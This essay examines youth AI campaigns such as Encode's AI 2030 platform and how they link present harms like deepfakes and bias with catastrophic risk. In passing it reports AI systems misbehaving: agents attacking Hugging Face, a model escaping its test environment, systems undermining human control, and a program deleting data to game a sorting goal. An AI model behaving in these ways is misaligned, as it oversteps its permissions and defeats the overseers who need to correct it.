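# How youth AI campaigns combine present harms with catastrophic risk

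## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and where youth groups entered it

Youth AI campaigns, led mostly by high school and college students, push governments to regulate artificial intelligence. Several of the groups campaign on both the harm AI systems already do, such as discrimination or sexual deepfakes, and the disasters more capable systems might cause. The best-known example is AI 2030, a list of 22 demands that the American group Encode Justice published in May 2024. Researchers and advocates had argued publicly for much of the previous year over whether the two concerns belong together, and some had concluded that concern about future disasters mainly distracts people from present harms.

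### The terms

*Present harms* are the damage AI systems already do: discrimination, surveillance, sexual deepfakes, harm to children from chatbots, and lost jobs. For example, a student might use an image generator to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count such imagery among the well-documented abuses of AI, along with scams, fraud and blackmail, though they found little systematic data on how common any of these are. The evidence on jobs and mental health is less settled. Using evidence up to December 2025, they found no effect of AI on total employment, only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They estimate that about 490,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of an acute mental health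 crisis, but they found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or lasting damage to society, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Biological weapons are the usual example of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

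California's legislators set a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk that same year. Their law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

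The definition's threshold is fifty people, so a person can work on catastrophic risk in this sense without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The single-incident rule also excludes harms that affect people one at a time. If a chatbot contributed to sixty separate suicides over a year, the definition would not cover those deaths.

*Extinction*, meaning that no humans survive, is the extreme case. It has never happened, so any example has to be a scenario. In the usual one, companies build machines more capable than people at nearly everything, the machines pursue goals of their own, and humans can no longer stop them.

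That scenario involves *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* compares several official definitions, including one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is roughly that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it to include cases where people passively hand over control as well as cases where systems actively undermine it, provided there is no clear way to regain control.

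No recorded case fully meets that last condition, but some meet it in part. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, counts the attacks as real harm and blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and containing the experiment poorly. A believer in catastrophic risk would call the same attacks a warning. The Singapore document takes a position between the two. It accepts that current systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control, but denies that this is evidence that these systems could cause a full loss of control.

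### Two communities

*AI ethics* here means the research and advocacy tradition centred on fairness, rights, labour and accountability in systems now in use. *AI safety* means the tradition centred on preventing catastrophic outcomes from more capable systems. The names are unfair because each also describes concerns of the other side. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and that a biased police algorithm is a safety problem for the people it affects.

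The ethics tradition grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both started in 2018. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it. Gebru said in an interview with the Ford Foundation (2023) that Google fired her. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with support from the MacArthur Foundation, so that researchers could set their own agenda away from the large technology companies. Some ethics researchers therefore base their distrust of what those companies say about AI partly on experience of working there.

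AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, but today's community consists largely of people who want to prevent human extinction. Many came to it through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available, or through longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws its safety literature from a list of labs and individual researchers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities and nonprofits. The companies that ethics researchers hold responsible for present harms therefore also produce safety research.

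The Future of Life Institute's funding deepened the suspicion. Fortune (2023) reported that the founders of the institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

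The two fields also differ in method. Ethics researchers tend to start from a system in use and the people it harms, who were often badly off already. Safety researchers tend to look for technical solutions to abstract problems, such as how to specify a goal so that a very capable system does not pursue it destructively. But Bristow and colleagues suspect that much of the quarrel comes down to how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Someone who considers the risk negligible will see money and attention spent on rogue AI as a waste, and may wonder who gains from it. Someone who expects such systems will think it futile to work on bias alone, since that does nothing to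 prevent a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues insist that these are stereotypes and that plenty of researchers fit neither, but much of the debate in 2023 followed them.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

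The letter's text covered more than extinction and already tried to address both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The signatories first asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, then whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Alongside the pause, they wanted audits, liability for harm and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content. Their first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major with Gebru and Mitchell.

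The letter did not persuade the four researchers it cited, who replied jointly on 31 March. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulation should aim at transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

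The disagreement was partly about who does the harm. The pause letter's signatories described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could control. The reply attributed the harm to companies and their managers, who make choices and can be held responsible for them. A regulator who accepts the letter's description will want to limit how capable systems may become, while one who accepts the reply's will want rules on data, labour and disclosure for weak and strong systems alike.

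Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported further objections that day. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the institute had also cited, had studied how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. She told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a researcher for one sentence did not mean the researcher endorsed the letter.

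Other critics attacked the philosophy of longtermism. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* relayed the charge that it has historical roots in the eugenics movement. That charge concerns the idea's origins and doesn't settle whether anyone can control a highly capable system. But it made cooperation harder, since few people will join a coalition with those they believe to be heirs of eugenics.

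Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement of only one sentence. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its release on 30 May. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

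The statement's brevity let people who agreed on little else sign it, but also left out present harms. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety did call it crucial to address the negative impacts people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But the statement circulated more widely than the press release. A writer for Fortune (2023) complained that the statement repeated the most criticised feature of the March letter by drawing attention away from propaganda and bias, and added that a risk can be societal in scale without being existential.

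The ethics community issued statements of its own that year. Members of the FAccT conference called on policymakers to use the tools that years of research on harmful algorithms had already produced. Gebru signed their statement, as did Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, all known for work on catastrophic risk. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared the statement and, as VentureBeat reported, cited a working group whose members thought present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. Some people in each camp were willing to endorse the other's concerns when they could accept the wording.

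### The youth groups

Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old from San Jose, founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in July 2020 to campaign against California's Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Courts would have relied on a statistical estimate of how risky it was to release a defendant before trial, instead of requiring payment. Opponents of such scores argue that they inherit the biases of the police and court records behind them. Voters rejected the measure that November, by a margin that Encode Justice puts at 13 points. The group's members then turned to surveillance and supported local restrictions in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle.

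Design It For Us, a second youth coalition, grew out of a 2022 campaign for the California Age Appropriate Design Code, a state law on children's online privacy. Zamaan Qureshi, then a student at American University, and fellow activists launched the coalition at the end of March 2023, when the argument over the pause letter was at its height. It focused on social media, and Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, sat on its advisory board.

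So neither group grew out of the AI safety community. Encode's main funder in 2023 was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, according to Politico's technology newsletter DFD. Revanur told the newsletter that the group had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI", and that a *New York Times* article that February about a manipulative chatbot had changed her mind. She was speaking about a letter in which ten youth organisations, including Design It For Us, asked Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. She called the letter the point at which Encode was "pivoting".

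The pivot went further on 25 October 2023, when Encode Justice published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute, whose pause campaign had set off the quarrel seven months earlier. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), the two groups told members of Congress to reject "the false choice" between documented harms and potential catastrophes. They asked for a federal licensing system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and behavioural manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before putting it on the market.

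This is a *combined framing*, in which a campaign describes present harms and catastrophic risk to its audience as parts of one problem. The licensing proposal was an unusually concrete version, because a single institution would have dealt with both. But licensing had already drawn an objection from the ethics side. After a Senate hearing, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had told The Verge that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on without real liability.

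Critics from AI ethics and AI safety object to combined framing for different reasons. The *distraction claim*, from the ethics side, is that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms, so adding it to a civil rights campaign helps AI companies. The *dilution claim*, from the safety side, is that adding present harms to a campaign on catastrophic risk weakens or hides its main demand. Revanur and her allies were betting that both claims were wrong. Combined framing could ease the dispute between the two camps or blur what a campaign is asking for, and the question becomes practical once a legislator offers to pass only some of the campaign's demands.

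## What AI 2030 and other youth platforms ask for

Encode Justice published *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) on 16 May 2024, the week before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI safety. The paper called on world leaders to meet its demands by 2030. Its five authors, aged 19 to 22, wrote for an organisation of about a thousand members, all under 25, which they saw as representing millions of young people.

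The platform has five chapters. Each describes a problem and then lists calls to action, 22 in all.

| Chapter | Calls | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | Disclosure of AI in political advertising; limits on deepfakes; protection of free speech and anonymity; labels on AI-generated content; constant signs that a user is dealing with a machine; a way to opt out of embedded AI; control over personal data; public education about AI; investment in tools to establish what is real |
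| Protect our fundamental rights and freedoms | 4 | Public impact assessments with independent audits; monitoring of systems in use; redress when a system violates someone's rights; research on bias |
| Secure our economic future | 3 | Research spending on AI that improves people's abilities instead of replacing them; a global retraining fund; openness to measures such as a universal basic income |
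| Ban fully autonomous weapons of destruction | 2 | A treaty against offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control; investment in AI for peacekeeping |
| Cooperate for a safer today and tomorrow | 4 | A global authority on AI dangers; a global research institute; wider sharing of AI's benefits and less environmental damage; national rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run |

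Thirteen of the 22 calls are in the first two chapters, which deal with deception and discrimination. Fourteen calls are addressed to governments, five to companies, and three to "public and private actors" together. All five company calls are in the first chapter, so no call on catastrophic risk is addressed to companies alone. This makes some sense, because a company can label its own images whatever its competitors do but can't stop them from building a dangerous model.

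Almost all the calls use "should". Only two use "must", and they require governments to protect free speech and anonymity and to give people redress when an AI system violates their rights. Word choice is weak evidence of priorities, but this one fits a group that began by campaigning against bail algorithms.

### Where catastrophic risk appears

Four of the calls directly concern catastrophic risk: the weapons treaty, the global authority, the research institute and the national rules for foundation models. The call on research spending might also count, because it includes a warning about "human disempowerment". AI safety researchers often use that phrase to mean humanity losing control of its future. But here it appears in the economics chapter, near a sentence about AI disempowering workers, so it could as easily mean people losing their economic value.

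The fifth chapter opens with the plainest description of catastrophe. New models might help non-state actors create biological weapons, and "rogue systems" might attack critical infrastructure and sabotage networks. As evidence, Revanur and her co-authors cite early reports that an AI intended for drug discovery could suggest tens of thousands of lethal chemical agents, and that users could trick OpenAI's GPT-4 into giving instructions for a bomb. In the fourth chapter, they add that AI could, at worst, power weapons of mass destruction.

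Nearly all of this concerns misuse. Even the rogue systems "might be used" to attack infrastructure, which implies that somebody is using them, whereas a rogue system in the AI safety sense acts against everyone's wishes. The phrase "intentional and unintentional misuse" also leaves no obvious room for a machine that pursues goals of its own. The end of the weapons chapter comes closest to that idea, with its fear that the instruments of war will be "unaccountable and potentially uncontrollable".

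AI 2030 never uses the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", or the phrase "loss of control". In their licensing letter of October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had asked for tests for "catastrophic risks such as loss of control and facilitated manufacture of WMDs". Seven months later, Encode Justice published AI 2030 under its own name and used milder terms. The institute may have supplied the earlier wording, but AI 2030's five authors had these phrases available and probably left them out deliberately.

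The demands are much stronger than the language. The global authority would set central safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the worldwide movement of large-scale computing hardware, with enforcement mechanisms to bind every participant. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and inspectors can count those chips. An authority that knew where they were would know roughly who could build such a model. Revanur and colleagues compare the task to nuclear nonproliferation. Stopping a biased hiring tool would not require tracking chip shipments, because such a tool can run on an ordinary server. The call makes sense only if some models are dangerous enough to justify something like arms control, but the text describes their danger in a few sentences and never specifies how bad the worst case might be.

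Even so, AI 2030 does not call for a pause on AI development or a limit on how capable systems may become. It also drops the licence that Encode Justice had requested the previous October. The closest it comes to demanding restraint is a remark that people should "focus less on boundlessly maximizing AI capabilities". This remark is part of the call on research spending, so a government could comply by redirecting some grants.

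In its call for a global authority, AI 2030 also makes a concession to business. It would discourage "excessive regulatory burdens on low-risk applications" to protect innovation and competition. The platform does not define low risk, which depends on whether the concern is present harms or catastrophe. Software that screens job applications cannot cause mass casualties, so it is low-risk by any standard built for catastrophes. But the second chapter treats hiring as a high-stakes use that needs impact assessments and independent audits. A software company that wanted to avoid those audits could cite the passage on low-risk applications.

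The authors expected some demands to be met sooner than others. When an interviewer asked which were closest to success, Adam Billen, one of the five, named labels on AI-generated content and rules for political advertising. Revanur said the global authority was one of the document's central demands but also among the hardest to achieve, because it would take years and meet resistance abroad. By this forecast, governments would act on deception long before they put the main safeguard against catastrophe in place.

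### How the text joins the two concerns

AI 2030 often lists the concerns side by side. It covers biological weapons, persuasion campaigns and attacks on infrastructure in three consecutive sentences, without ranking them. A little later it describes a moral duty to "confront existing risks and future-proof for oncoming ones". People who worry about elections and people who worry about engineered viruses can both sign such a list, but it gives neither group a reason to care about the other's problem. It also gives no guidance to a government with the money or the votes to tackle only one.

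AI 2030 makes a stronger link when it treats present harms as early signs of worse ones. It begins with a fake audio recording of a party leader planning to buy votes, which spread in Slovakia two days before a parliamentary election. It calls 2024 "only the canary in the coal mine" and warns that trust in information and institutions could collapse. It notes that the party lost but offers no evidence that the recording was the reason. Likewise, it moves from the semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine to fully autonomous weapons, and from chemical agents to biological ones.

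In each of these examples, a present harm grows into a larger one of the same kind. Fake recordings lead to a public that believes nothing, and today's drones lead to deadlier ones. This is a sensible way to argue about misuse, because people who misuse a weak tool will probably try to misuse a strong one. But AI 2030 never connects discrimination to catastrophe in this way. Its second chapter describes wrongful arrests of Black Americans after faulty facial recognition, and a British algorithm that predicted exam scores and penalised schools in poor areas, but it warns only of more surveillance and more discrimination. The early-warning argument therefore leaves out the harm that brought Encode Justice into politics. The introduction claims generally that harms "will only proliferate" as AI grows more capable, but that claim needs its own argument, because a more capable system might also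 make fewer mistakes in recognising faces.

AI 2030 also proposes one remedy for both present harms and catastrophic risk. It wants governments to found a research institute modeled on CERN, the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle physics. The institute would make AI models "more equitable, controllable, and understandable". Its researchers would study fairness, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Of these, interpretability is the most likely to help with both problems. A method that showed why a model had rejected a loan application might also show that a model was planning to deceive its developer.

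The institute would still do less for either concern than the platform suggests. The platform acknowledges in its second chapter that "even if AI systems were technically unbiased", the way institutions use them could do harm. A police force can use a perfectly accurate system in neighbourhoods it already overpolices, and research into the model's fairness will not prevent that. Research on control has a similar limit for catastrophic risk, because a controllable model would also obey a user who wants to build a biological weapon. Better control would help against systems that act on their own, which the platform hardly mentions, but much less against the deliberate misuse it does describe.

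The document unites its demands with a claim about young people as a generation, who it says have "the most to gain" and "the most to lose". An 18-year-old will indeed live with the consequences of today's decisions for longer than a 70-year-old senator, whether those consequences are biased courts or a disaster. That is a good reason to listen to young people, but it gives little help in choosing an AI policy because it supports every demand in the document equally. Some of the harms also have little to do with age. The document itself says that low-wage workers and the Global South will suffer most from automation, and both groups include people of every generation.

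### One call worked through

The last of the 22 calls asks individual governments, especially those of the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom, to act without waiting for an international agreement. It asks them to track the training of foundation models, require evaluations of the most advanced systems, make developers liable for negligence, and apply their existing laws on competition, consumer protection, intellectual property and discrimination.

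If a biased screening tool rejects a woman's job application, tracking does nothing for her, because it shows the government who is training large models, not which employers use screening software. Evaluations might help if the tool ran on one of the most advanced systems and the evaluators tested for bias, but the call doesn't require either. To use the liability rule, she would have to learn that software had scored her application, then show that its developer was careless and that this led to her rejection. The employer who chose the tool may be more to blame than the developer, but the new rule doesn't cover employers. Her best hope is existing discrimination law, which applies without special rules for foundation models. The impact assessments and the right to redress from the second chapter would also help, by exposing the bias and giving her somewhere to complain.

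If a company were training a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, tracking would be valuable because officials would learn of the model while there was still time to ask questions. An evaluation could reveal what the model can do, but the call does not specify whether it comes before release, who carries it out, or what happens if the results are alarming. Officials might learn that the model is dangerous and have no power to keep it off the market. Liability would mainly deter companies rather than compensate victims, since the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any company could pay. The laws on competition and discrimination would contribute almost nothing.

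The call combines two separable policies. Tracking and evaluation address catastrophe, while the existing laws address discrimination, and a legislature could adopt either without the other. The 2023 licensing proposal was harder to split, because it would have kept an advanced model off the market for failing on either fairness or safety. But it might not have covered a crude screening tool.

### Platforms that leave catastrophe out

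A year before AI 2030, the ten youth organisations behind the letter that Revanur called a pivot made much simpler requests. InfluenceWatch's profile *Encode Justice* dates the letter to May 2023. According to DFD, the signatories wanted more young people on oversight and advisory boards and called on policymakers to "improve technical literacy in government". On visits to congressional offices, Revanur had almost always met a staffer who handled judiciary or commerce, and she had found that state legislatures tended to be worse.

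The worries included manipulative chatbots and, more broadly, the possible development of artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as a person across most tasks). But the reported demands concern who makes policy and how much those people understand, and would not restrict deepfakes or test frontier models. Groups with different fears could therefore sign together, and politicians could respond without giving up much. Soon afterwards, Revanur was invited to a discussion of AI hosted by Vice President Kamala Harris, according to TIME's *Sneha Revanur*.

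Design It For Us released its own AI platform later in May 2024. The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* lists the platform's seven principles. The group wants to make AI companies responsible for safety, require strict transparency and reporting, give young people a meaningful role in decisions, and "address the business model". It also wants to promote suitable uses of AI without blocking the benefits and to allow AI in classrooms under clear restrictions, but it opposes using AI to replace human skills.

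The coalition puts present harms first and leaves out catastrophic risk. A company's responsibility for safety could in principle extend to biological weapons, but the coalition's leaders talked about robocalls that imitated President Biden, floods of machine-written news articles, and "shallow fakes", alterations to a politician's message too slight for viewers to notice. They also explained the cause differently. Zamaan Qureshi, the co-chair, argued that the companies behind social media were also behind AI and were repeating their effort to collect people's data and control the market. If he is right, the remedy is to change how companies make money, and how capable their models become matters less.

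Qureshi called the platform "complementary" to AI 2030, which Design It For Us had also signed. The coalition could keep to the subject it knew and leave bioweapons and chip shipments to Encode Justice. This avoids the awkward transitions in AI 2030, but someone who reads only one of the documents gets only part of the agenda.

The coalition also sought evidence of public support by surveying likely voters with the liberal think tank Data for Progress on 15 and 16 May 2024. In the survey, 67% supported safety checks and third-party testing of tools such as Snapchat's chatbot before people use them. After hearing about new AI tools for classrooms, nearly nine in ten wanted such tests before students used them. Few people would answer no to these questions, and the results reported by The Up and Up include nothing on catastrophic risk, so they provide little evidence of whether voters wanted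 the rest of AI 2030.

A very different group produced the declaration that young people presented at UN headquarters in New York on 12 August 2026. More than 600 young people attended the summit, according to Global Issues' *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (2026), and the International Organization of Youth ran it with help from the ambassadors of the Bahamas and Dominica. At the end of the day, according to the UN transcript, the organisation's founder, Ali Mustafa, read out a first draft of eleven articles and asked for a show of hands after each. The attendees adopted the draft, but the UN and its member states did not, according to CADE's *Youth delegates present AI governance declaration at the UN*. The organisers hope to bring it into UN negotiations.

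The declaration first calls for young people to sit on national and international AI bodies with full voting rights, which goes well beyond the advisory seats that the American groups requested in 2023. It then calls for investment in electricity, internet connections and devices for underserved communities. The other articles cover AI education, privacy, transparency, regular audits for bias, human oversight, workers, the environment, minority languages, and the safety of children. The declaration does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, catastrophe, or autonomous weapons, which have their own chapter in AI 2030.

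The article on human oversight comes closest to the subject. Where AI helps run water, energy or health systems, a qualified person would keep the authority to inspect, override and disengage it at any time. This guards against losing control of a particular system, but it would not apply to an experimental model in a company's laboratory, even if that model broke into the water utility from outside. The article on children rests on a more ambitious principle. Platforms would have to protect children from exploitation and manipulation as a condition of operating, not just respond after the damage is done. Applying the same principle to frontier models would lead to something close to the licence of 2023, but the delegates applied it only to children.

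Most speakers at the summit asked for more AI, or for fairer access to it. IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development, summarised the declaration as a call for participation and access. Some speakers wanted fewer rules. In the transcript of the morning session (United Nations, *Youth and AI Summit*, 2026), Yael Potter, the 17-year-old founder of an educational platform, opposed heavy restrictions on AI development and described students as young as 14 who had become financially independent by using AI in their businesses. Omar Al-Qurashi, a student speaking for Oman, compared the talk of limits to his parents' early suspicion of the internet. In the afternoon, a speaker from the United Nations Association of the USA complained that workers in poorer countries earned as little as $2 an hour labelling violent material to make AI models safer. He objected to treating young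 people as future users of AI when some already did the work behind it.

All these people belong to the generation AI 2030 claims to speak for. They have the same long future ahead of them as Encode Justice's members, but they drew different conclusions from it. A student without reliable internet has an obvious reason to put access ahead of chip monitoring.

### Platforms that put catastrophe first

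By the autumn of 2026 the American groups had changed their language. On 16 September Encode and Design It For Us signed a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories, who included many older organisations, wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. AI 2030 does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential", and Design It For Us had not addressed such risks at all in its own platform.

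The demands were also stricter. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and mandate audits by independent evaluators. Both demands address a weakness in AI 2030's last call, which required evaluations but didn't specify who would conduct them or by what standard. Present harms now get only a brief mention near the end, where the letter lists extra safety requirements for children's chatbots among "other important measures" that deserve attention. It makes no separate demands about discrimination or jobs. Both youth groups were now willing to sign a document that put catastrophe first, but this doesn't show that they had lost interest in these subjects, because the letter is a coalition's text on frontier AI and not the full programme of either group.

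The political setting had made this easier. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a month in which a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over existential risk went viral, the company's chief executive called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators, meanwhile, blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through Congress. A youth group that warned of existential risk might have sounded eccentric to a senator in 2024, but by September 2026 people inside the leading AI companies had publicly given the same warning.

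A youth-led agenda followed a month later. Gold (2026) reported its four top goals in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, published by the news site Semafor on 21 October. The first is to prevent catastrophic risk. The others are to let states pass their own AI laws, protect people against digital fakes, and favour design that helps and protects them. The four goals omit discrimination, jobs and autonomous weapons, which are the subject of nine of AI 2030's 22 calls. The present harms they do cover are ones that young users are likely to meet on their own phones. The headline mentions only protections for young users, although catastrophic risk is first on the list of goals.

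Of the four goals, the one on state laws most fully combines present harms with catastrophic risk. It opposes *preemption*, a federal law or policy that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models, while other state laws restrict deepfakes. A broad federal ban could remove all of these laws at once, so campaigners who care only about deepfakes and those who care only about bioweapons have the same reason to oppose it. The signatories of the September letter similarly asked Congress to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. AI 2030, written for world leaders, has no equivalent demand. It tries to join the two concerns through a research institute and claims made on behalf of a generation, but neither gives the two sides as direct a reason to stay together as a bill that would hurt them both.

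## The case for campaigning on both

A federal ban on state AI laws gives campaigners with different fears a reason to fight it together, but it doesn't explain why one organisation should spend years on both biased courts and biological weapons. In their 2023 letter, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute argued that AI governance is "not zero-sum" because good rules could both limit present harms and reduce the largest future risks. Four months later, the institute interviewed Revanur for its podcast. The notes for the episode, *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024), list "the illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety" among its topics.

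That phrase could mean that the two dangers have the same causes or the same remedies, that one leads to the other, or that people who worry about one usually worry about the other. A person can accept any of these claims without the rest.

### Common causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan defended the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which they had helped draft as volunteers. Critics had told them that the statement distracted from present harms. They replied that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes.

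One root is technical, since nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan's example is an algorithm that was supposed to direct health care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a measure of need. Because of institutional racism, less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. AI safety researchers fear that designers of more powerful systems will make the same mistake, specifying a measurable goal that differs from what they want, and that the systems will pursue that goal. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) mentions a program that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it all, because that was the quickest way.

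The other root cause is haste combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and drove them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to push organisations into replacing workers with increasingly autonomous systems, until AI runs much of the economy and the armed forces.

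Secrecy worsens both present harms and catastrophic risk. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Revanur said that the most capable models were no longer available to the public, and that companies disclosed little by default about the risks of using them internally. A rejected job applicant faces a similar problem on a smaller scale if the employer won't explain how its software scored her.

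Haste and secrecy do seem to be common causes, but the technical root explains fewer of the harms than Brauner and Chan suggest. It has little to do with the deliberate misuse that accounts for most of the catastrophes in AI 2030. The health-care case also differs from loss of control, which is so frightening because the system could stop people from correcting it. Once somebody noticed the error in the health-care algorithm, its designers could change the formula.

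The Dutch case complicates the political side of the argument because a tax authority has no competitors and isn't a technology company. A campaign aimed only at Silicon Valley would have missed it.

Some catastrophic risks may be better described as scaled-up versions of present harms than as results of the same causes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes several risks this way, including the permanent loss of political power through the undermining of democracy, which researchers on social harms already study on a smaller scale. Revanur made a similar point in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (The Ink, 2024), saying that many of AI's problems come from its amplifying "the worst of human nature and human society and human institutions". For instance, AI gives politicians who already spread lies a better tool for spreading them. But she thought other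 threats were new, such as instructions for making biological weapons, and she was unsure whether amplification explained those.

### Common remedies

People who disagree about causes can still want the same laws. Laws requiring independent audits are the usual example. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan argue that a strong auditing regime could also catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself.

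The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* went a step further by taking its proposals from others. Two came from the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had been suspicious of licensing. AI Now wanted the developers of general-purpose models to remain liable for harm even when another company builds the product. The center agreed, because it expected developers who may have to pay for biased or false output to think about safety earlier.

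AI Now also wanted regulators to examine how developers train their models, so that companies would have to answer for their choices of data and design. The center supported this partly because closer scrutiny of data would slow the development of more capable systems. The center's third proposal, from the EU's draft AI Act, was that a person should be able to override an automated decision, for example to reverse a biased ruling or switch off a dangerous system.

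*Red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may also serve both concerns. Tokson and his co-authors, all law professors, note that testers who check a model for abusive output can also learn how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. They also argue that combining the two concerns helps politically. When a new danger appears, legislators can amend an existing law against present harms more easily than they can start from nothing. Fear of catastrophe also brings in money and support from people who would never have campaigned about privacy.

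The argument is especially simple for whistleblower protections, because an employee who knows that her company ignored warnings about children and one who knows that a model broke out of its test environment both risk their jobs by speaking out. According to Encode AI, Illinois has combined several of these remedies in one law, which from January 2027 will require third-party audits and incident reports and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

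But two remedies with the same name may require very different work. The California State Assembly's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, points out that the tools that score people are relatively simple and narrow and fail in different ways from frontier models. An auditor of a hiring tool compares its results for different groups of applicants, while testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon requires biologists and access to the model before its public release.

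These audits could share legal provisions for a right of access, independence from the company, and a regulator who acts on the findings. But a legislature could split this remedy as easily as it could split AI 2030's last call, by applying all of these provisions only to frontier models.

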